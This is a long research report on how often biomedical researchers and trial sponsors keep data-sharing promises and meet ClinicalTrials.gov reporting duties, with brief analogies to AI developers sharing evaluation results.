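Danchev and colleagues also report a much lower figure, with only two of the 334 datasets, both from the same trial, openly available on a journal's website. This is a poor measure of whether researchers kept their promises, because hardly any had offered open access. Most had told readers to apply to the researchers themselves (143 papers), a repository, a company or a committee. Danchev and colleagues could readily check only the repositories, and checking the rest would require someone to request the data.

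### What happens when somebody asks

Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, examined every article that BioMed Central's journals published in January 2019 and found 3,416 with a data-sharing statement. In 1,792 of these, the authors had indicated that they would share their data on request. The researchers requested the data and received it for 122 of the 1,792 articles (6.8%).

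Gabelica (2021), in *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications*, the doctoral thesis behind the study, describes how the request was made. Between January and May 2021, about two years after publication, Gabelica emailed each corresponding author from a personal account and sent one reminder to those who didn't answer. He had a confidentiality agreement ready for anyone who wanted one. The results were:

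- 77 emails bounced and 1,461 authors never replied;
- 254 authors replied, and just under half of them sent data;
- nearly all the datasets that arrived were in a form that another researcher could reanalyse.

Of the authors who replied without sending anything, 14 cited patients' consent or an ethics committee, 12 no longer had access to the data, and one wrote, "What advantage will I get from sharing?" Ten asked for a signed agreement, got it, and stopped replying.

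A more determined researcher would probably have done better. Gabelica was studying data sharing and had no scientific question to answer with the data, which at least one author gave as a reason not to bother. Ten authors directed him to a web portal where he could have applied for the data, but he did not. Still, these cases are few compared with the 1,461 authors who never answered, and a data-sharing statement is worth less than it seems to a reader if only persistent people can get the data.

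The 6.8% comes from biomedical papers of every kind from anywhere in the world, and Gabelica did not record who had funded them, so it is not a figure for NIH grant holders. It also covers only promises to share on request, which let researchers put off all the work until someone asks.

Gabelica and colleagues conclude that authors who promise data on request are no more likely to send them than authors who write no statement. There is little direct evidence for this. In an earlier survey of 619 trials in anaesthesia and pain research, also in the thesis, authors sent data for one of the 24 papers with a sharing statement and 23 of the 595 without one. Both rates are about 4%, but the first is based on a single shared dataset.

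The review *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2023) gives a broader comparison. Success rates for data requests ranged from 0% to 100% across seven studies of authors who had offered their data on request, and from 0% to 30% across seven studies of authors who had written nothing about availability. In two studies of authors who had declared their data unavailable, no requests succeeded. These ranges are too wide to measure the effect of a statement, but they suggest that authors who offer their data are somewhat more likely to share it than those who say nothing.

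Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, asked less of authors. They emailed 419 authors in cardiology, general medicine, emergency medicine and orthopaedic surgery who had written that data were available on request. They asked whether these authors were able and willing to share the data needed to replicate the main result, and roughly when, but not to prepare or send anything. A third (137) replied, a much higher response rate than Gabelica got.

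Of those 137, 43 were able or willing to share, 49 would share if certain conditions were met, and 26 refused. The abstract wrongly says that 31% of authors "ultimately provided access". No one provided any data, and the 31% leaves out everybody who ignored the email. Of all 419 authors, 10% agreed to share as they had offered in print, or 22% counting those who set conditions. Some of the 43 would presumably not have sent their files if Archer and colleagues had asked for them, so the actual sharing rate could be close to Gabelica's.

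### Writing the statement and sharing the data

Journals are much more successful at getting data-sharing statements than at getting data. Archer and colleagues examined cardiology journals and found statements in 96% of papers in *Circulation*, which required them, compared with 6% in the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, which had no policy.

In a sample of cancer papers, compliance was higher with rules requiring a data-sharing statement than with rules requiring authors to share their data. Hamilton, Page and colleagues (2022), in *How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available*, read a random sample of 306 cancer papers from 2019 and looked up each journal's policy. Of the 51 papers in journals that required a statement, 45 had one (88%). Of the 29 papers in journals that required all authors to share their data, 14 had done so (48%). The two sets of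 papers overlap but are not the same, and some of the 15 that did not share may have had good grounds, since such policies can excuse authors whose data would identify patients. Six papers were also subject to a rule that authors share their analysis code, and none complied.

Even so, the odds of sharing were nearly ten times higher in journals that required it than in journals with no policy, although with so few papers the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 31. Authors in journals that only encouraged sharing were no more likely to share than authors in journals with no policy. Authors who had to write a data-sharing statement shared more often than those who didn't, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Hamilton and colleagues adjusted for the journals' policies on sharing the data itself.

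The *BMJ* review puts these results in a wider setting. It combined 105 studies of sharing in medical and health research. For papers published between 2016 and 2021, the pooled estimate is that authors of 8% declared their data publicly available (95% confidence interval 5% to 11%) and that 2% had actually made them available (1% to 3%). The two estimates come from somewhat different sets of studies, so it doesn't follow that exactly a quarter of the declarations were true. (The 16.4% that Lawrimore and colleagues measured in NIH-funded papers is also a rate of declarations.)

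| Journal's policy | Declared public data | Actual public data |
|---|---|---|
| Authors must share | 65% | 33% |
| Authors are encouraged to share | 17% | 8% |
| No policy | 17% | 4% |

These estimates by policy are much less certain, because only two to six studies contributed to each. The interval for actual sharing under a mandate runs from 5% to 69%. At journals that required authors to share data on request, an estimated 21% of requests succeeded. None of the 105 studies measured compliance with a funder's policy, so the review cannot show whether researchers keep promises to NIH more often than promises to journals.

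The most telling result may be that the estimated rate at which authors declared their data available rose from 4% in 2014 to 9% in 2020, while actual sharing showed no clear increase.

Some statements are much more reliable than others, though. In the cancer sample, 59 papers stated that their data were already public and where to find them, and for 49 of these (83%) the data were in an accessible place. That rate may be unusually high, because the cancer papers had the highest rate of actual sharing of the 25 samples in the *BMJ* review's estimate. But Vorland and colleagues found the data 90% of the time when a paper named a repository, and Nuijten, in *Promised Data Unavailable?*, recalls that an earlier study of hers found the data for 71% of the PLOS articles that promised them.

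These rates are far above the 19% for trials whose authors named a repository they planned to use and the 7% for those whose authors offered data on request. This is probably because authors who can give a link have usually done the work of sharing already, while the others still had to do it after their paper was out, when they had less reason to.

### Cheap to write and seldom checked

The wording of many data-sharing statements suggests that they take little effort. *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) sorted 47,593 statements from the first two years of the journal's data policy. Nearly a third of the papers, 15,128, used the same sentence: "All relevant data are within the paper and its Supporting Information files." Federer and colleagues did not check whether this was true, and for many of the papers it may have been. But papers usually contain summaries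 of the data, and summaries would not satisfy the policy. Only about a fifth of the statements pointed to a repository, the method PLOS strongly recommended.

Editors made sure that papers included a statement, and by 2016 fewer than 1% of *PLOS ONE* papers lacked one. They were less careful about what the statements said. One published statement directed readers to "the XXX database", with more Xs in place of the accession numbers. Another included a note from the authors that the link would work once the article was published. Both were still online when Federer and colleagues wrote, a year or more after publication.

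More recent evidence from dentistry is similar. *Data Availability Statements of Publications in Journals* (2026) covers 998 papers. Where journals required a statement, 97% of papers had one, but in 80% the authors only offered the data on reasonable request, and in 6% they linked to a repository. Where journals did not require a statement, only 0.5% of papers linked to a repository. So the requirement may have produced some deposits, along with many offers that took no effort to make.

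After publication, readers must check for themselves whether data have been shared, and they can do little if they haven't. Nuijten and a doctoral student wanted to verify a trial, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2023, that compared mindfulness-based therapy with standard cognitive behavioural therapy. The authors had made an unusually specific commitment to put the data in their university's repository when the journal accepted the paper, and to let anyone use them for any purpose after a 12-month embargo. In 2025, after the embargo had ended, Nuijten and her student asked for the data. After nine months of emails, they had received no answer.

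They also complained to the journal, which replied that it encouraged sharing but did not require it, and that "there is nothing the journal can do to mandate approval of your request". Nuijten objects that the journal does require a statement, and this one was false. The editors could at least have written to the authors. They could also have published a correction stating that the data are unavailable, issued an expression of concern, or retracted the paper until the authors complied.

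This is one case, told by the person whose emails went unanswered, but it fits the wider evidence. Martin-Rodriguez, Fernandez-Gonzalo and Moher (2026) describe compliance with data-sharing policies as low and enforcement as weak. In Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* (2026), Moher adds that journals publish very little about how they monitor sharing, which makes the size of the problem hard to estimate.

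### What would make a statement worth more

Data-sharing statements are useful even when nobody enforces them. Nuijten could show that the trial's authors had broken a promise only because their statement named a place, a date and a condition. Without it, she would have had an unanswered email and no grounds for complaint. The studies in this section that compare promises with data also depend on published promises. A vague statement doesn't have this advantage, since "available on reasonable request" lets the author call any request unreasonable.

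Statements also seem to work better when authors have to deposit the data first. The journal *Ecology Letters* used to require only a statement with each submission, then began to require a link to the data or code. *From policy to practice* (2025) compared 201 submissions from before the change with 291 from after it. Formal compliance fell, because a link is harder to supply than a sentence, but the percentage of submissions with a link rose significantly. Judged by compliance alone, the new policy would have looked worse than the old one. The comparison is limited because the researchers could not confirm that the linked data were complete, and because ecologists rarely have to protect patients' records.

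Most proposals for reform involve checking or enforcing data sharing. Moher wants journals to confirm that they can access the data before they accept a paper, and to stop accepting offers to share on request. *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing*, by Naudet and colleagues, calls on the ICMJE to adopt a stronger policy and enforce it in all its journals. The *BMJ* review recommends periodic audits, which could start by simply testing whether the links work. Such checks would take editors' time, but a few journals have already decided that they are worth the time. At *Psychological Science*, where Nuijten is on the team, staff verify the reported numbers before publication.

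For a frontier developer, the equivalent of the weakest statement would be a written promise to share evaluation results with qualified researchers on request. The company would get credit as soon as it published the promise, and each researcher it later ignored would know only about their own email. The promise would be worth more if it specified the layer of data (item results, say, or full transcripts), the recipient and the date. It would be worth most if the company had already deposited the files with an outside body and gave the reference number in the system card. The biomedical percentages should not be applied to frontier developers, because there are few of them and a government institute is harder to ignore than a stranger with a personal email account. The developers' own record of keeping promises is better evidence of how often they follow through. But offers to share on request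 did so badly in medicine because most of the work was left until after the author had been rewarded, and that would be equally true of an AI company.

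## Did trial sponsors report results when the law required it?

Most of the researchers discussed so far were academics, and what they had to share depended largely on what they had promised. Clinical trials are also covered by a US law that gives sponsors, the people or organizations responsible for a trial, less choice about what to report. Sponsors of medicine and medical device trials generally have a year after a trial ends to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website. The law applies to drug companies as well as universities, covers bad results as well as good ones, and allows fines. This is the closest parallel in the evidence from health research to what outsiders want from AI developers, because companies have to publish the results of tests on their own products even when those results might hurt sales.

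### What the law requires

Congress created the duty to report results in 2007, in section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The duty applies to trials of drugs, devices and biological products (such as vaccines) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The law exempts phase 1 trials (the first small tests of a drug in people), observational studies and early feasibility studies of devices. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), written from FDA's perspective, estimates that the law covers fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023.

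The sponsor, the company or institution that starts the trial, is usually responsible for registering it and reporting results, though it can pass this duty to the lead researcher. The responsible party must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. Results are due a year after the primary completion date, which is roughly when researchers collect the last measurement of the main outcome. The results must include how many people started and finished the trial, their characteristics at the start, the outcomes with their statistical analysis, and any harms. FDA training slides also list the full protocol and the statistical analysis plan.

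According to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's guide for sponsors, sponsors must report results whether or not the product ever reaches the market. A regulation that took effect in January 2017 extended this requirement to unapproved products, but for trials that ended earlier, FDA still requires results only if it has approved the product. A company seeking approval can legally delay results until as late as two years after completion by certifying that it needs more time, and any sponsor can request an extension or a waiver.

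A sponsor who breaks the law risks a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, and potentially another $10,000 a day until it posts the results, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Finalizes Enforcement Procedure for ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*. The daily fine starts only if the sponsor has not fixed the problem within 30 days of a formal notice. Inflation had raised the daily fine to $14,724 by 2025, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

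Sponsors post only summaries and keep each patient's records, much as an AI developer publishes a system card without item results or transcripts. Compliance with the law is therefore evidence of whether companies publish required summaries, but only weak evidence of whether they would share the underlying data.

### Registration shows what is missing

NIH has trouble checking data sharing partly because it doesn't know which datasets a project produced. Trial registration solves that problem for results by creating a public record around the time the first patient enrols, before anyone knows how the trial will turn out. The public can then see when results are missing.

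Outsiders can then do much of the checking. The website *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, uses the registry's records to list each sponsor's overdue trials and how many days late each one is. It also adds up the fines the US government could have imposed. The institute built the site because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance, and it did not need any sponsor's cooperation.

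However, the registry data are not enough to determine which trials the law covers. In a reply to campaigners who wanted stricter enforcement, the FDA (2024) explained that no algorithm can reliably identify these trials, so its staff have to check each case by hand, often against confidential documents. Outsiders' lists of overdue trials are therefore estimates.

Registering a trial also does little by itself to get its results reported. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined registered trials that had ended more than 13 months before October 2020. About nine in ten had no results on the site. Only four of the trials due to report fell under the US law. Some of these universities had probably published in journals instead, but they had clearly not chosen to follow the registry's deadline.

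AI evaluations mostly lack even a public list of planned tests. If a frontier developer runs 30 tests for dangerous capabilities and reports 25, a reader of the system card can't know about the other five unless the company announced its tests beforehand.

### The audit of NIH-funded trials

NIH extends the reporting duty to every clinical trial it funds, including phase 1 and behavioural trials that the law leaves out, as a term of the award. For trials that the law does cover, the law also requires NIH to verify that grant holders have submitted any results due before it releases more grant money, and to give those who are late 30 days to submit them.

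The HHS Office of Inspector General audits the federal health department, which includes NIH. In *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial* (2022), it checked whether results had been reported as the law required for all 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020. NIH's own scientists had run half of these trials, and outside institutions such as universities had run the other half.

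| Results | NIH's own scientists | Outside institutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted on time | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Submitted late | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Not submitted | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| All trials | 36 | 36 | 72 |

Just under half of the trials (49%) met the deadline. When the auditors checked again in February 2022, 14 of the 25 missing results had been reported, and one trial no longer owed any because it had never recruited a participant. By then, 61 of the remaining 71 trials (86%) had reported results, either on time or late.

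The two groups in the audit differed most in what happened after a missed deadline. Of the 16 NIH scientists who missed theirs, 11 later submitted results, compared with one of the 21 people at outside institutions. NIH had sent a notice of noncompliance to 15 of the 16 scientists but to only one of the 21 outsiders, the same one who later submitted (299 days late). NIH scientists also got reminders starting about six months before the deadline, while outside institutions got none. The pattern fits the idea that notices help, though NIH scientists may take the letters more seriously because NIH employs them.

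NIH had stronger tools that it did not use. An official told the auditors that NIH did not restrict funding over missing results because doing so would cut off money to the entire institution. A penalty that falls on a whole university for one researcher's lapse is hard to impose. Of the 37 parties who had missed the deadline, 21 began a new NIH-funded trial before submitting the results of the old one.

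Some results were late for mundane reasons. Researchers complained that the registry was hard to use, that its format differed from the one they had used to propose their trials, and that new entries could overwrite old ones.

NIH agreed with the auditors' criticism. Since January 2022, its own scientists have risked losing approval for future trials, and in the worst case their jobs, if they fail to report results. NIH told the auditors that all of its scientists who owed results had since reported them, but this was NIH's own account and covered only a few months. For outside institutions, it promised automatic checks that would hold the next year's award until the results were in, much like the penalty that worked for papers. NIH has since sent grantee organisations more than 300 letters about potential noncompliance. According to its page on the audit, the inspector general's office marked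 all three recommendations as implemented in March 2023. This shows that NIH changed its procedures, but a second count of the trials would be stronger evidence that reporting improved.

### How much is missing overall

FDA (2026) reported in April that, in its internal analysis of all kinds of sponsors, 29.6% of the studies that were past their deadline and very likely covered by the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. On 30 March, it had sent reminders of the law to more than 2,200 companies and researchers connected with more than 3,000 trials. Some of those trials were publicly funded. Some may have submitted results that were held up in the registry's quality control, so 3,000 is not a count of trials that had submitted nothing.

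The 29.6% covers only trials that never reported results, so a trial that reported three years late counts as having reported. Reporting on time is considerably less common. *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov* cites a finding by DeVito and colleagues that 1,722 of 4,209 trials due by September 2019 (41%) had reported within the year. Although the two figures come from different years and somewhat different sets of trials, together they suggest that many sponsors report eventually and a large minority report on time.

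It is harder to tell whether reporting is improving. *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* (2024), a poster by Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, put the share of trials with missing results at 23%, or over 4,000 trials. The difference from 29.6% could reflect a real decline or only a different choice of which trials to count. *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, a note by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that FDA did not disclose the period it had examined or the mix of drug and device trials.

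Even with weak enforcement, trials covered by the law report results far more often than others. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 811 completed trials of one class of diabetes drugs. The law covered 124 of them, and 110 of those (89%) had posted results. Of the other 687, 177 (26%) had done so voluntarily. Differences between the two groups must explain some of this 63-point gap, but probably not all of it, since the law excludes small early studies and trials with no connection to the US.

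### Letters, notices and fines

FDA first sends a "pre-notice", a letter that warns of a possible violation and gives the recipient 30 days before FDA looks at the case again. If the violation continues, FDA issues a formal notice of noncompliance, which starts another 30 days. It can seek the daily fine only after that period. In its 2020 guidance, FDA said it "generally intends to seek civil money penalties" from anyone who still has not acted, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

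FDA has sent more than 200 warnings but has never issued a fine. By April 2026, it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to the lawyers Wicks and Clissold in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (2026). The table on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties lists the eight notices and no fines. FDA has since sent two more noncompliance letters, to the companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, 2026). It had previously warned Duchesnay about a missing result from a trial of a morning-sickness drug in pregnant teenagers.

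The letters seem to work well on their recipients. Ramachandran and colleagues used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the pre-notices from 2013 to April 2021, of which 57 concerned missing results. Craven (2021) reports in *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* that half of the recipients who submitted did so within 22 days. Curtin and colleagues put compliance after these letters at over 90%.

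Formal notices, which FDA sends to people who have ignored a pre-notice or answered it inadequately, have mostly worked too. FDA has closed six of the eight cases in its table. In a typical closing letter, it told an Italian medical foundation that the foundation appeared to have addressed the issues. FDA sent the closing letters three and a half to ten months after the notices, well beyond the 30 days after which fines become possible, though the results may have arrived sooner.

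FDA sent its first formal notice about unreported results to Acceleron Pharma in April 2021. The company had completed the trial in June 2017, so the results were due around June 2018. It ignored the pre-notice FDA sent in July 2020. Enforcement led the company to report the results more than three years late, and FDA closed the case in December 2021.

Three things limit what we can conclude from the 90%. FDA investigates before it writes to a sponsor, so it may pick cases where the violation is clear and the sponsor is easy to find. It has also closed some cases without getting results because the company no longer existed. Nobody knows how many recipients were about to post anyway, although a median of 22 days is quick for results that were already overdue.

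The bigger limit is how few letters FDA sends. Its 232 pre-notices over 13 years amount to less than a tenth of the number of trials behind the March 2026 messages. Campaigners had asked for at least 250 a year, but FDA refused in 2024, saying its staff had more urgent work. It also said fines are slow because it would have to prove the violation at a hearing before an administrative judge, and the sponsor could then appeal to a departmental board and to a federal court. FDA did agree to one of the campaigners' requests and now publishes its pre-notices, which adds some embarrassment for sponsors.

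The FDA also said its inspectors had found few violations in more than 430 inspections of sponsors since 2017. That is hard to reconcile with 29.6% of results being missing, unless the sponsors the FDA inspects are more careful than the rest.

### Companies reported more often than universities

In nearly every comparison, companies did better than academics at reporting results, even though they have more money at stake. *Publication of clinical trials on medicinal products* cites a large study of the European Union's trial register and adds its own figures for trials authorised in Hungary. *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia* gives figures for completed Saudi trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, and the study of diabetes drugs also separated trials by funding.

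| Trials with posted results | Companies | Others |
|---|---|---|
| EU register, up to December 2016 | 68.1% | 11.0% |
| Trials authorised in Hungary (EU register) | 73.1% | 11.1% |
| Diabetes drugs (any industry funding against none) | 46.1% | 11.2% |
| Completed trials in Saudi Arabia | 48% (119 of 247) | 4% (26 of 686) |

These gaps overstate how much better companies are at obeying US law, because all the comparisons include trials that the law does not cover. Company trials are more likely to be covered, since companies test products they want to sell. Even among covered trials, though, DeVito and colleagues and an earlier study by Anderson found lower compliance in trials funded by NIH and other US government bodies than in those funded by industry. Califf and colleagues agree that universities have improved but still lag. In 2012, *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov,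 What Makes it Happen?* found that companies were already ahead and sometimes posted results when the law did not require it.

Organisation probably explains much of the difference between academic and company sponsors. In academic trials the sponsor and the investigator are often the same person, as Hoffmann, Grossmann and Widmann note in *Academic clinical trials* (2022). That person may have moved to another project or university by the time the results are due. A drug company has staff whose job is to meet regulatory deadlines. Califf and colleagues cite interviews with trial personnel in which confusion about the requirements was the main obstacle to reporting, and an experienced central office was one of the keys to success.

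Companies also need FDA's approval for their next product, so a poor record is an unnecessary risk. How they treat studies that FDA has specifically asked for gives some support for this. RAPS's *Study* (2026) reports that sponsors completed the studies required or agreed at approval for nearly nine out of ten drugs, and published the vast majority of the results. For later trials of products approved without any such requirement, *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* found results on the registry for 204 of 300 (68%). The two reporting rates are not strictly comparable, because the first also counts results published outside the registry.

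This evidence is more encouraging about AI companies than the evidence from data-sharing statements. Danchev and colleagues found that companies sponsoring trials promised to share patients' data less often than NIH-funded researchers did. Companies seem to be good at giving a regulator a defined document by a deadline, but less willing to volunteer more.

### Are bad results the ones that go missing?

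When FDA announced its messages, its commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of far too often "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results." The announcement gives figures for how many results are missing but not for how many of those were unfavorable, so it doesn't support his accusation.

Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise sponsors, accept that a few sponsors may be hiding something but blame most failures to report on missed deadlines, staff turnover and unclear responsibility. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), two lawyers at Hogan Lovells say that sponsors often do not know they must report results, or focus on a journal article and miss the reporting deadline. These lawyers have an interest in defending their clients, but the rest of the record partly supports them. Universities usually have less money at stake in a bad result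 than companies do, yet they leave more results unposted, and people determined to hide a result would be unlikely to post it three weeks after receiving a letter.

There is little direct evidence. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* examined completed trials that had posted results and aimed to show one treatment was better than another. Only half gave an estimate of the effect or a p-value for the first main outcome, and 60% of those reported a statistically significant result. Among the trials that gave neither, the share with significant results seemed much lower. So some sponsors may meet the reporting requirement while making disappointing results harder to interpret. The study could not show whether unposted trials did worse than posted ones, because that would require the missing results from another source, such as FDA's confidential files.

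Companies have deliberately withheld some harmful results. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* refers to numerous examples of potentially harmful data being withheld, and such cases were part of the reason for the law. It is unclear how many of today's missing results were also withheld because they showed harm. Even a few could matter more than all the results that sponsors forgot to post, since a doctor loses little from an unposted trial that would have confirmed what everyone already knew.

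### When withholding pays

Suppose a sponsor does think it through. It gains from withholding a result if

B > p × F + R

where B is the benefit of keeping the result back (including the work saved), p is the chance of a fine, F is the size of the fine and R is the expected damage to its reputation. At $10,000 a day, a year of fines comes to $3.65 million.

| Chance of being fined | Expected fine at $10,000 a day | At the 2025 rate of $14,724 a day |
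|---|---|---|
| 10% | $365,000 | $537,426 |
| 1% | $36,500 | $53,743 |
| 0% | $0 | $0 |

Even a 1% chance of the full fine should be enough to deter an academic who would save perhaps $5,000 worth of staff time by not reporting. A company that expects a failed trial to wipe $100 million off its market value would ignore even a certain fine if that were the only penalty.

The chance of a fine has so far been close to the one in the bottom row. If FDA has fined nobody over some 3,000 overdue trials, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases) puts the chance per trial below about 0.1%. The expected fine is then at most $3,650. This estimate assumes that the trials are independent and that the future will resemble the past, but a single well-publicised fine could quickly change what sponsors believe.

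On these numbers, fear of fines cannot explain why about 70% of covered trials have results. Reputation, professional habit and the fact that many results are harmless to publish may explain some of this reporting. The condition also leaves out sponsors who never made the calculation because they forgot or did not know about the duty to report. A reminder can get these sponsors to report even if p and F stay the same, which is probably why cheap letters have worked so well.

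The law is much better designed to deter permanent refusal than delay. The daily fine begins only after a formal notice and a 30-day grace period, so a sponsor can wait for the notice and then post the results without paying anything. A company that wants to withhold a bad result for a year or two, perhaps while it raises money, therefore takes almost no financial risk.

Other penalties could make the right-hand side larger. Courts can issue injunctions, prosecutors can bring charges, and a university could lose grants worth far more than $3.65 million. But each penalty also has to be multiplied by the chance that someone will use it, and NIH told its auditors that it preferred not to use them.

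Both p and R depend on somebody noticing that results are missing. Registration makes that likely for a trial, because anyone can look up when its results were due. If an AI company never announced a safety evaluation, p and R would both be close to zero, however large the maximum fine.

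## Why did researchers withhold data, and do AI developers have the same reasons?

A drug company that hides a failed trial is protecting a product. Most academic scientists have no product to protect, and many withhold data because they still hope to write papers from it. A rule that removes one motive may do nothing about another, so compliance in one group may not predict compliance in the other. For example, an embargo can reassure a scientist who wants to publish first, but it would do little for a company that expects a lawsuit.

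### Papers earn more credit than datasets

Universities and funders judge scientists largely by their papers and citation counts. NIH acknowledged this in its *Request for Information on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact* (2026), which asked the public how it could reward other work, including data sharing. A dataset earns its producers much less credit, even though it may supply material for several papers.

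Clinical trials show why early sharing can hurt the researchers who share. A trial team usually publishes its main finding as soon as it can, then turns to its other planned analyses, often with little money. *Data Sharing*, an article on the medical editors' proposal for trial data, stresses how much these later papers matter to junior scientists. If the team releases its dataset with the first paper, a better-staffed group could publish one of the planned analyses before it does, which scientists call scooping.

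Preparing data also takes time that a scientist could spend writing. NIH concedes that researchers who share well-documented data may publish less often than colleagues who don't, which is a particular problem early in a career.

Embargoes are the usual compromise because they give the producers a head start without letting them keep the data forever. The medical editors proposed six months after publication, while many researchers wanted two years, or five for some large or complex studies. *Why don't we share data and code?* cites evidence that supports an embargo of about two years. Researchers publish most papers from their own datasets within two years of the original publication, whereas the number of papers citing open datasets peaks five years after release. A two-year embargo would therefore protect most of the producers' own papers and delay relatively little outside use.

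NIH's old 12-month embargo on genome-wide studies seems to have worked fairly well. *Codifying Collegiality* (Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell, 2014) surveyed geneticists who had recently worked on such studies. Of the roughly 90 who had to deposit their data, 96% said they had, and 77% of the depositors said they submitted their first paper within the 12 months. Both figures are self-reported, and the geneticists had a repository and a firm requirement as well as an embargo.

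### What the surveys measure

The geneticists were part of a larger survey of life scientists at US institutions in 2013. The abstract gives a sample of over 1,600, but the methods section reports 1,165 completed questionnaires from 2,853 eligible people, a response rate of 41%. Pham-Kanter and colleagues asked whether various policies had encouraged sharing, discouraged it or had no influence, and whether any influence was large or small. Of the respondents, 65% said NIH's policies had encouraged sharing, and 25% said universities' technology-transfer policies, which protect inventions the universities might sell, had discouraged it.

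The paper gives no percentage for fear of being scooped. Its best evidence on this is an earlier survey that Campbell and colleagues ran in 2000, in which 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had withheld some data in the previous three years. The wish to protect a scientific lead was an important reason.

Researchers who withheld data faced few consequences. Only 4% of the scientists in the 2013 survey had ever complained to a funder, journal or professional association about a colleague who refused to share. Another 17% had stopped working with the colleague, and 5% had refused to share their own data in return.

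In the latest State of Open Data survey, 69.2% of researchers said they receive too little credit for sharing data, according to Digital Science's *Longest running study into open research practices shows strong researcher adoption* (2026). The question was "Do you think researchers currently get sufficient credit for sharing data?" (HKUST Library, *The State of Open Data 2025*). Two companies and the publisher Springer Nature ran the survey, which covers all fields and drew more than 4,700 responses from 151 countries. Most respondents have felt since 2020 that researchers get too little credit, although the gap has narrowed slightly (Emery, *Open data sharing*, 2026).

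A researcher can think that sharing data earns too little credit and still see no danger in it, so the 69.2% does not measure how many researchers fear scooping.

The survey also shows that support weakens when sharing becomes an obligation. According to HKUST Library, 80.9% of respondents support open data, but strong support for a national mandate among US researchers fell from 52.9% in 2016 to 29.7% in 2025. Some who no longer strongly support a mandate may still support it mildly.

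### How often does sharing lead to scooping?

Outsiders probably don't often take the results of researchers who share their data, although the best direct evidence comes from ecology. Some ecologists had argued that studies following wild animals or plants for many years should be exempt from data-sharing rules, because outsiders would take the results of decades of fieldwork. Evans (2016) tested this in *Gauging the Purported Costs of Public Data Archiving for Long-Term Population Studies*. Of 1,264 data packages that authors from four journals had archived before 2014, 72 came from population studies lasting at least five years. Five of those were still under embargo, which left 67 that anyone could download.

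To find outside use of the archived data, Evans searched for citations of each data package, read the articles that cited the original paper, and emailed the authors. He found no article in which independent researchers had reused the data, and none of the 35 authors' replies mentioned one.

With no cases in 67 datasets, the rule of thumb used earlier for fines puts the upper limit at about 4.5% (three divided by 67) if the datasets are independent. Some came from the same populations, so the true limit is somewhat higher. Evans also ended his search in November 2015, when the newest packages had been public for only about two years. That is too early to catch most outside use if outside use peaks after five years. The search is a better test of scooping, because scooping can only happen while the original team still has papers to write, but teams that run 30-year studies may have papers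 left to write for a long time. The five teams with embargoes of five or ten years may also have had the most to lose.

Evans's result is also a problem for supporters of sharing. If nobody used the data, the authors lost nothing by releasing them, but science had not yet gained much either. Medical data can attract more outside use. Outsiders wrote 53 papers using data from the heart institute's repository, though most of the trials in it led to no such papers.

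Other evidence also suggests that scooping through shared data is rare. *Open research practices*, a commentary on rules for open data, calls scooping a common concern with "few attested cases". In *On the Lack of Consensus over the Meaning of Openness*, a small study of scientists' views, six respondents said someone had scooped them. In four of these cases, two teams had simply been working on the same problem. The one malicious case began with a poster at a closed meeting, so an embargo on datasets would not have prevented it.

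The fear can affect behaviour even when the event is rare. A doctoral student who needs three papers from one dataset could lose a third of her thesis if it happens once, and she gains little by taking even a small risk to help strangers.

### The "research parasites" dispute

This resentment got a name in 2016, when Dan Longo and Jeffrey Drazen, the deputy editor and editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published an editorial setting out arguments against data sharing. One was the worry that it would breed "research parasites", people who live off datasets that "frontline researchers" had created. *From Rosalind Franklin to Barack Obama*, an article on data sharing in genomics, calls the phrase "rather unfortunate". It reports that critics responded with letters to several journals and a series of blog posts, and that Longo and Drazen followed with a more nuanced account of how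 data producers and reanalysts should work together.

Some of the critics adopted the insult. The Research Parasite Awards, presented each January at a computational biology conference in Hawaii, honour scientists who make good use of other people's data. *Hiding in plain sight*, written from a self-described parasite's perspective, argues for reuse but says that reanalysts should know the literature well enough to choose a suitable dataset and should test their findings with further experiments.

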